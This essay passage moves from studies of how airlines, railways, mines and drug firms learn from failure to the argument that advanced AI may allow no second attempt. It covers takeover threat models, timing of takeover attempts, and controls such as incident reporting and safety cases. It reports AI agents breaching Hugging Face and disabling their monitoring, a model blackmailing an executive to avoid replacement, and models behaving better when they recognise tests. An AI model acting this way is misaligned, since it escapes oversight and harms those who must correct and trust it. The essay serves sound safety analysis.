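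The largest airlines did not benefit from variety. They improved as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because they had departments to study other airlines' accidents, or because the FAA put more pressure on them. Railways also learn from each other. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was well above or below the level it aimed for, it gained less from its own experience and more from other railways'.

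*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a newer analysis of American freight railways over the same years, found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own. The lessons reached them mainly through outside agencies, which investigated accidents, made recommendations and wrote rules. The paper concluded that "failures are too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". In aviation, the TWA crew never heard about United's near miss on the approach to Dulles in 1974 because airlines did not yet have a shared system for reporting near misses.

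### How long the lesson lasts

Madsen also studied 20,864 American coal mines, which had 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon* gives the results of this 2009 study. A fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one by 7% for only one year.

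An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so if the lessons of an accident last five years, they are nearly always lost before the next one. Madsen suggests that staff turnover, which was 37% a year in the industry, explains much of this loss. If workers left at that rate regardless of how long they had been there, about 40% of those present at an accident would remain after two years, and 10% after five.

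A fatal accident also made one 2.5 to 3% less likely at every other American mine. This reduction is much smaller than 85%, but it applies to thousands of mines. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so it would prevent roughly one a year nationwide, while the mine that had the accident would avoid about one every 300 years. The wider effect grew stronger after three or four years, probably because regulation had tightened by then, and rules stay in force after the workers who remember the accident have left.

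Launch organisations seem to forget more slowly. Madsen and Desai modelled forgetting and estimated that organisations kept 89% of what they learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, 56% of the learning from a failure would remain after five years, compared with less than 1% from a success. Launch organisations tend to document why a rocket failed, and those records remain when staff leave.

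Drug companies can forget a failure because they turn their attention to something else. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler followed 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more tests and published more articles connected to clinical trials. They later became less cautious and returned to developing new products.

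In UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, Polidoro says none of the companies managed to focus on safety and innovation at the same time. The researchers attribute the drift away from safety to staff turnover, complacency, investors and new executives. The regulatory sine curve follows the same pattern, but in a drug company the rules can loosen without anyone lobbying for it.

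In that study, a serious error could be a drug's withdrawal, a new boxed warning, or the FDA's refusal to approve a drug. The refused drugs had not reached the market, so companies may be able to learn caution from a failure that harmed no customer. But the researchers combined all three kinds of error, so their result does not show whether a refusal makes companies as cautious as a withdrawal does.

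### Doubts about the evidence

Some of this learning may be a statistical artefact. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) applied the usual methods to artificial data in which no organisation learned anything, and still found strong learning from failure. It lists the launch, airline and 2007 railway studies among those that use similar methods.

A made-up example shows one way companies can appear to learn from failure when they haven't. Many companies each launch two rockets, and every launch has an independent 10% chance of failing. To see whether companies change, a researcher compares each company's two launches, which is informative only for companies with one success and one failure. About half of these companies failed first and then succeeded. The rest failed on their second launch, so they had no launch after the failure. Every launch that followed a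 failure in this group therefore succeeded, although no company learned anything.

Bennett and Snyder then applied improved methods to records of liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. That does not prove that airlines and launch companies failed to learn, since surgery may differ from both. But the sizes of the earlier effects can't be accepted without further checking. The journal gave the article its best-paper award nine years later, and the committee's comments in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) describe a "fundamental methodological flaw" that had shaped the conclusions of a whole literature.

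Madsen's coal-mine study is not among their examples, but the 85% reduction is based on few events. If mines that had a fatal accident were no more dangerous than average, the 938 accidents would have been followed by only seven or eight repeats within two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one.

*The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* reports that biotech companies learned more from successes than from failures, and that the only failures they learned from were those late in development. Failures at other companies were followed by more failures at their own. This conflicts with the evidence from railways. However, a drug's failure in trials may show only that a disease is hard to treat, while a derailment usually has a cause that other railways can remove.

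### Learning from samples of one or fewer

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that when events are too rare to learn from by repetition, organisations can learn more from each event and also learn from events that did not happen.

An organisation can learn more from an event by examining more aspects of it. The result of a decision may take years to appear, but people can immediately examine how they made it. The organisation can also collect several interpretations, because an engineer and a pilot will notice different things. It can judge the event by several standards too. The Senate report on the false missile alarms of 1980 judged them by whether anyone had taken an irrevocable step, while Congress's auditors judged them by how close the forces had come to taking one.

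March and colleagues used the term "near-histories" for events that nearly happened. Because an outcome is partly luck, one crash or one safe landing is weak evidence of how dangerous the approach was, and near misses help show what else could have happened. People can also construct hypothetical histories, as nuclear engineers do when they trace sequences of failures that have never occurred.

Near misses are hard to interpret. March and colleagues pointed out that a pilot who avoids a collision has shown both that the danger is real and that pilots can deal with it. Suppose each piece of insulation that hits a space shuttle has a 5% chance of destroying it. Nine strikes in a row would then be harmless 63% of the time, and a manager who saw them could sincerely conclude that such strikes were safe.

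Organisations are also least likely to collect reports of near misses when they most need them. Madsen later studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency put less emphasis on safety.

Another limit is that people can agree on a lesson that is wrong. March and colleagues distinguished reliable learning, which gives an organisation a stable, shared account of what happened, from valid learning, which helps it predict and control what happens next. An organisation needs some agreement before it can act, but the pressure to agree can shut out the better explanation. Soviet officials shared an account of Chernobyl that blamed the crew, though the fault was largely in the reactor. There may be no second event to expose such a mistake.

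Hypothetical histories also contain only what somebody thought to include, so people can learn nothing about tsunamis from a risk model that leaves them out. March and colleagues accepted that their methods could not guarantee true conclusions, better performance or even survival.

Aviation has gone further than most industries in trying to learn from more than its failures. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) proposes learning from all operations, including flights on which nothing went wrong, because fewer accidents leave airlines less to learn from. But deciding which features of a normal flight matter for safety still requires knowledge that came largely from past crashes.

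### The failures missing from the record

Well-known cases of reform are a biased sample. People study Enron and Three Mile Island because their failures became public and someone was left to change the rules. Arthur Andersen oversaw Enron as its auditor, but it collapsed before it could reform. The anthropic shadow is the extreme form of this bias, in which nobody survives to record the failure.

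The cases also leave out failures that stayed hidden. Suppose 100 serious failures happen, the public learns of 30, and 20 of those lead to a reform that works. A historian who studies only the public failures will find that two-thirds led to a working reform, although only one-fifth of all the failures did.

Even the failures that led to no reform are often known only because of a later disaster. Few people would have heard of the valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977 if the same kind of valve had not stuck open at Three Mile Island. There must be other ignored warnings that no inquiry has examined, either because the danger was never real or because the disaster has not happened yet.

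Studies of whole industries avoid much of this, because they include organisations that nobody has written a book about. But organisations can drop out of the data during the study period. Suppose that 100 airlines have had an accident, and that half have an accident rate of 2 per 100,000 departures and half a rate of 8, so the average is 5. If 30 of the worse airlines go out of business, the average for the rest drops to about 3.7, and the industry seems to have learned even though no airline's rate has changed.

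Haunschild and Sullivan reduced this risk by repeating their analysis comparing each airline with itself, and the results held. That comparison is open to the illusion in the example of the two launches, so each method only partly corrects the other's error. Haunschild and Sullivan also had to leave out 929 of their 2,710 yearly observations, because an airline with no accidents or incidents in the previous three years had no causes to measure. They corrected for this statistically, but the safest airlines still contributed least to the evidence.

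The record also omits prevented failures, which makes institutions look worse than they are. Frances Kelsey's caution over thalidomide is famous because the drug was on sale in 46 other countries. If every regulator had refused it, nobody would have known there was a disaster to avoid.

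## The argument that advanced AI may allow no second attempt

In all eight cases, somebody survived to learn from the failure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot always count on this. *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work against such risks, because nobody would be able to apply what was learned.

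Some AI researchers think advanced AI carries a risk of this kind. Their argument has four steps:

1. At some point, AI systems will be able to take power from humanity if they try.
2. If they succeed, people will not be able to correct the mistake.
3. All earlier evidence comes from systems that could not take over, and conditions were different for that very reason.
4. So whatever keeps AI safe has to carry over from tests that people can survive to a first case that they might not.

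Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list on MIRI's website of reasons for pessimism about alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. He wrote that humanity has to get it right on the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt at which failure would kill everyone. He thought that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

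### Whether AI systems could take over

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage. This means, roughly, that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then, people can rely on the systems being too weak. Afterwards, they have to rely on what the systems choose to do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes four kinds of advantage:

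| Kind | What would be enough for a takeover | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from others | Fair, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several agents try together, and are able to coordinate | Worse, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Worse still, because cutting their communications would not help |
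| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Better than in the short term, because people have time to notice and respond |

Many takeover stories involve a single agent. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins from them, then persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that such stories leave out the rest of the world. He argued that before any system could do this, other AI systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human technology.

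Carlsmith also thinks people could stop any single agent from gaining such an advantage by keeping power spread out and defences strong. He is less hopeful about groups of agents. A company might need one superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) to protect its network from another, and the company's safety would then depend on the two not joining forces. Agents could also try to seize power at the same time without a shared plan, for instance when a war makes success more likely.

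Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that power would change hands so abruptly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the danger depends on how much power people give AI systems, however capable the systems become. Organisations hand over power slowly, because they first want to see the systems work reliably in less critical settings. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop after being told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, largely because each round of road testing had to be safe enough to allow the next.

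The July breach weakens part of this objection. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face, so a slow and careful handover of power would not have stopped them. But breaking into one company for two and a half days falls far short of disempowering humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies are where AI could gain physical power fastest. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually but still sees a good chance that a takeover would look like an abrupt coup.

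### A failure that nobody could repair

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). He calls an undertaking irretrievable if a bad enough failure removes the chance to try again.

His first example is Viking 1, a NASA probe that worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers could never visit it, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the radio link they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact.

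A repair mechanism therefore makes an irretrievable failure less likely but doesn't rule one out. AI developers have repair mechanisms too, such as monitoring, retraining and shutdown. A faulty battery update damaged Viking's antenna by accident, but an AI system that wanted to avoid correction would have a reason to attack these mechanisms deliberately. OpenAI has reported that AI agents inside the company were able to disable their monitoring, so this worry is not only theoretical.

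Yudkowsky agrees with his critics' common reply that many AI failures would be minor, but argues that a large project can fail irretrievably even when most failures of its parts can be fixed. A new shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but its founders usually get only one chance before the money runs out. France could lose many soldiers and fight on, but after its defeat in 1940 it could not go back and extend the Maginot Line.

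Another objection, raised in the discussion under his post, is that every extinction is irreversible, so calling AI a problem with only one attempt adds nothing. One answer compares two defences against an asteroid heading for Earth. If people can send a mission to deflect it, see the mission fail and send another, they have a time limit but more than one attempt. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they can't learn whether it works until the asteroid arrives, when it is too late to build a better one. Switching on a superintelligence is like relying on the shield, because a hostile superintelligence could stop people from ever switching on another.

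A disaster is not likely just because it would be irreversible. Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but people don't worry because it almost never is. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. His example is the Moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised in conditions similar enough to the real ones.

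There may also be more than one critical try. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects each generation of AI to help build the next, with a new chance of disaster each time. If two critical tries each had an independent one in three chance of failing, the chance of getting through both would be 44%. Taking into account secrecy, optimism and racing between companies, Kokotajlo suggested an 80% or 90% chance of failure if the companies keep to their present course. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower because governments might agree on rules that change that course. These figures are judgements, and he called his comment "off the cuff".

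### Why tests that people survive may mislead

Yudkowsky's second example is Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and went silent in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the fuel lines and exploded. NASA had experience from earlier probes, test chambers on Earth and excellent knowledge of the physics, but none of these reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

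For AI, the gap between tests and real use could be wider, because a capable system may notice that it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, even though a thief who thinks ahead will return the ten. Kokotajlo imagines a spacecraft whose software contains a setting that engineers must switch on for every test and off for every real flight. The setting affects many other parts of the program in ways nobody can inspect, so a hundred successful tests would be weak evidence that the first real flight would succeed.

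Yudkowsky's 2022 list adds an argument about timing. One problem he expects is that a system will behave well to deceive its makers. If nobody knows when this problem will appear relative to the others, the natural guess is somewhere in the middle. About half of the other problems would then first appear after it, when the system's good behaviour would no longer be reliable evidence that it is safe.

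Christiano replies that developers do not need safety to survive one drastic leap, because they can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance, in systems too weak to do much harm. The number of other problems that come later then hardly matters, because researchers who solve deception can trust what they see and study the rest, and if they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise call deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can look inside their own systems and use AI to detect it.

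Gradual improvement does not fully answer the worry, because a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a system would attempt a takeover once it thought its chance of success was at least 90%. A minor technical improvement that raised its estimate from 85% to 91% would be enough to make it try. Tests of the earlier version would have shown nothing unusual unless researchers could see what it was planning.

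Kokotajlo suggests that developers could make the critical try less novel by testing a system in situations very similar to its real use, while preventing it from recognising the test. They could also make the try less critical by adding layers of monitoring and paying AI systems to cooperate.

### How much has to carry over

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar complaint. In a 2026 post, Yudkowsky replies that he never meant this. He gives the example of Mars Observer, which would have failed sooner without earlier probes. NASA had learned a great deal by then, but not enough to prevent the failure.

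That answer settles what Yudkowsky means but leaves open how much is enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote in the discussion that the two sides disagree about a quantity and that the post offers no way to estimate it. A made-up example shows why the quantity matters. Suppose the first AI systems able to take over have a number of hidden faults, and each fault left in place has an independent 10% chance of causing an irretrievable disaster. Researchers have some chance of finding and fixing each fault beforehand, independently of the others.

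| Chance of fixing each fault beforehand | Chance of avoiding disaster with 40 faults | With 4 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 66% |
| 50% | 13% | 81% |
| 90% | 67% | 96% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.6% |

Research with a 90% chance of fixing each fault cuts the risk per fault from 10% to 1%. With 40 faults, this raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 1% to 67%. That improvement supports Christiano and Marks, but the remaining one in three chance of losing everything supports Yudkowsky. With only four faults, the same research would leave a 4% chance of disaster. Nobody knows how many faults there would be, or how many of them would show up in a system that cannot yet take over.

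Marks has since restated his position, saying that every level of AI ability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work done with weaker systems can change that probability substantially. This work includes alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and getting weaker AI systems to do useful research. He says Yudkowsky often points out ways such work could fail to help, but does not often engage with the most plausible reasons to expect it to help.

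Christiano also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Kokotajlo is less sure that companies would use this help. In several of his group's war games, the AI systems told company heads that they could not reliably align the next generation in time, and the players in charge overruled them because competitors were close behind. Real companies do not always keep racing, since OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their training after real incidents.

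### The AI system's own first attempt

The argument also applies to an AI system that tries to take over, which might not get a second attempt either. It would be doing something no AI has done before, against opponents it could not fully test itself on, and if it failed, its developers could retrain it or switch it off. People who find this persuasive expect clumsy attempts before competent ones, which would give humanity a failure it could survive and learn from.

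Whether this happens depends on how long a system will wait. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so the odds may improve over a series of systems, with no single day on which a decisive advantage arrives. Suppose five successive generations would succeed with probabilities of 5%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 95%, and all of them want power. If a system values success at 1, failure at 0 and not trying at w, it gains by trying once its chance of success is above w.

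A system that expects its developers to replace it within months has little to lose by trying. If w is 0.1, the second generation tries, and people have an 80% chance of stopping it. If w is 0.9, perhaps because each generation expects the next to share its aims, no generation tries until the fifth, and people have a 5% chance of stopping it. Replacing models rapidly may therefore make early, failed attempts more likely.

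Christiano doubts that AI systems could hide their abilities while they waited, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things and training weeds out systems that hold back. But hiding an aim may be easier than hiding an ability, because a system can do excellent work while it waits.

People would also have to respond well to a failed attempt for it to help. Christiano himself thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the Covid pandemic lowered his estimate. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post predicted that a company that caught its system plotting would carry on because stopping would let OpenAI catch up.

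### Losing control without an event

The argument so far has assumed an attempt that somebody could notice, even if too late. *What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slower way to lose control. AI makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, and those differ from what people want. If a city judges its police by the number of reported crimes, AI systems may find ways to cut the reports without cutting the crimes. At first people notice and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, the difference gets harder to see, and people lose most of their influence over where society is going so gradually that no particular day stands out as the turning point.

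His second story also builds up quietly, but it ends suddenly. Companies and governments come to depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed together. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, the systems fail during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay thought the most likely failure starts even earlier, when competition favours organisations that leave humans out of their decisions, and that any decisive advantage for the AI systems would come later as a result.

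In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain why humans might gradually lose control even if no AI system sought power. Governments serve people partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, work and serve in the army, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. States that live off oil depend less on taxing their citizens and often listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, many more institutions could end up in that position. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to resist losses in others, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws.

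This kind of failure would be very hard to correct by reacting to scandals. Each decision to replace a person with AI might be sensible, so there would be no accident to investigate and no single cause to trace. The harm would resemble the heart attacks from Vioxx more than a plane crash. People could try to reverse course at any point, but each year they would have less money to do it with, and their votes would matter less.

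Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intended. People could then ask their own AI advisers to warn them and protect their interests. Kulveit and colleagues reasonably answer that a loyal adviser can tell workers they are losing their bargaining power but cannot make an employer need them. The outcome would depend heavily on who owned the AI systems and whether governments shared out the proceeds while voters could still force them to.

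Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that human work would become unnecessary. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI systems and telling them precisely what to do. They worry far more about slow harms, such as inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy, than about a sudden takeover. But they doubt that the slow harms would end in extinction or a permanent loss of control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom they cite, argues instead that many smaller harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe.

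In *Which Future?* (2026), Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, argues that markets might not prevent slow harms. In his view, companies supply safety well when customers quickly see the harm caused by its absence, as with airlines. They supply it badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. He expects many of the harms of advanced AI to be slow, hidden or shared. He also argues that no one can solve alignment permanently, because each new kind of powerful AI would raise the problem again, even for AI systems worried about their own successors.

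### Observations that would change the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, in a precise sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either nothing or certainty, apart from any attempt to deflect it, and further measurements settled the matter. They think research could likewise show whether the danger from misaligned AI is real. Each side's argument implies observations that should move the other:

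| What to observe | Would strengthen the argument for a single attempt | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods on each new generation of AI | New kinds of failure that earlier generations gave no hint of | Methods keep working, and researchers predict the failures that remain |
| Behaviour in tests and in real use | Systems behave worse when they believe nobody is testing them | No difference, even when researchers can read the systems' internal reasoning |
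| Attempts to escape control | Few, well hidden and well prepared | Early and clumsy, followed by repairs that last |
| AI compared with trained people at forecasting and persuasion | A clear and lasting advantage for AI | Little or no advantage |
| Use of AI in high-stakes work | Organisations hand over control within months | Organisations take decades and demand proof at each step |
| Governments and companies that rely heavily on AI | They respond less to voters and workers | They respond as much as before |

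The row on forecasting and persuasion comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their view that people can keep control of AI rests partly on this prediction, since a system that could talk its supervisors into anything would be much harder to contain. They would give little weight to an AI that was good at raising money for charity, because people often donate willingly. A fairer test would be whether AI could persuade people to do something that clearly harmed them, but researchers cannot easily run it for ethical reasons.

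Yudkowsky would probably find evidence that researchers understand their models most persuasive. He compares today's AI developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict which new ones would. The comparison would no longer fit if researchers wrote down in advance how a much more capable model would behave, including where it would fail, and were right for several generations in a row. Good behavior alone would not persuade him, since he expects a dangerous model to behave well too.

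No observation can completely settle the argument before a system exists that could take over. Researchers might make successful predictions about ten generations of AI systems, but all ten would be systems that could not have taken over. Those predictions would be good evidence about the eleventh generation if it differed from the tenth about as much as the tenth differed from the ninth, and researchers would have to judge whether it did before switching it on.

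## Controls that do not wait for a failure

If the decisive failure might leave nobody to learn from it, overseers need other sources of evidence. They can study smaller failures, provoke failures in tests, or require developers to make a case that a system is safe before it runs. They can also limit how fast and how widely developers proceed. Other industries have used each of these controls, and AI companies and governments have started to adopt them.

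### Reporting incidents and near misses

When companies have a duty to report, overseers can learn about failures that might otherwise stay private, much as they do from confidential ASRS reports in aviation. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

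The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds cyberattacks and gives deadlines:

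| What the model was involved in | Days to make a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of the model | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they do not apply to failures it has not noticed. OpenAI notified the Commission within three days of tracing the Hugging Face breach to its agents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public.

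Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists therefore think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official says it can if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code supports the official's view, since it covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

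OpenAI did not formally report every incident. In September outside researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm an attempted break-in. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no official report on RubyGems or on a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, which the wording of the Act makes easy.

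Near misses are a larger gap, because the Code asks for data on them only in reports on serious incidents. A developer whose agent escapes its test environment without harming anyone may not have to report it, yet aviation learned most from near misses once crashes had become rare.

California's SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July breach arguably doesn't meet this last condition, because it did little damage. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell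 whether an event meets such conditions without the information a report is supposed to supply. They would require companies to report anything unexpected that reveals advanced abilities or failed safeguards, and let them combine and anonymise some reports.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill, now considers choosing the narrower law a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI also wants the law extended. In August it asked for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, Engadget reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

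An overseer can also seek out information. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Employees can also contact the office anonymously through a channel described in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026). The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not offer the waiver of penalties that pilots get.

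Even a full set of reports would describe only systems that people had managed to contain. It could reveal weak test environments and recurring kinds of misbehaviour, but not what a much more capable system would do.

### Failures provoked on purpose

Testers can also provoke failures where they should do little harm. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but the test showed, without harming anyone, that the model was capable of blackmail.

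A test is much less informative if the model recognises it. In a variant of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The model's stated belief may not have caused the difference. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models were fairly good at telling tests from real use. Shown one transcript of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

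Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it cannot tell tests from real tasks, 300 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, testers need about 3,000 for the same chance. If it recognises every test, no number of tests will be enough, and the clean record will look like evidence of safety.

Testers can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning, or interfere with its internal signals that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed such signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Suppressing them is the most promising answer to the problem, but it depends on finding the right signals. The EU's Code asks developers to document how a test environment differs from real conditions, which at least lets others criticize the assumption that test results carry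 over.

Deliberately provoked failures can also escape the test. Before the test that led to the July breach, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Ashby's warning about lethal trials therefore applies to such tests as well.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, made before that use begins. The operator has to convince the regulator, as a drug company does under premarket approval. British nuclear operators worked in a similar way for decades, and offshore oil companies had to do the same after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended in 1990 that each operator identify its own major hazards and show how it controlled them, because following detailed rules had not been enough. Regulations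 followed in 1992, and no British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. Equipment and inspection also improved over that period, so safety cases are not the only reason.

A safety case can also give false reassurance. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review of the accident, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, yet the project went ahead as if the work were complete.

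In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer could make in a safety case for AI: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or a trusted AI adviser has judged it safe. The inability argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it fails once systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The others depend more on evidence that a deceptive system could fake.

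In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Moving the safety case to that stage makes sense, because the July breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. It is also harder, because the model does not exist yet and the evidence has to come from earlier models and from the controls around the training.

A safety case for July's test would probably have claimed that the test environment was cut off from the internet. The claim would have been false, because the agents found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages. Writing the case would not have revealed the flaw, but a good reviewer might still have asked what would stop the agents if the isolation failed, and how soon anyone would notice. Like a nuclear risk model, a safety case omits whatever its writers did not imagine, so it needs a reviewer who gains nothing by accepting it.

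### Small steps that can be undone

Developers can release a system to a few users, watch for harm and then widen access. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months because it feared misuse. It had found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the largest.

Suppose releasing a system brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe, which has a 90% chance, and 200 units of harm if it has a serious flaw. Releasing it everywhere at once produces an average loss of 11 units. If a limited trial takes 1 unit to run and always reveals the flaw, with 5 units of harm when there is one, the average becomes a gain of 7.5. If the trial reveals the flaw only half the time, the average is a loss of 2.25. The value of a limited trial therefore depends mostly on whether it reveals the flaw before full release.

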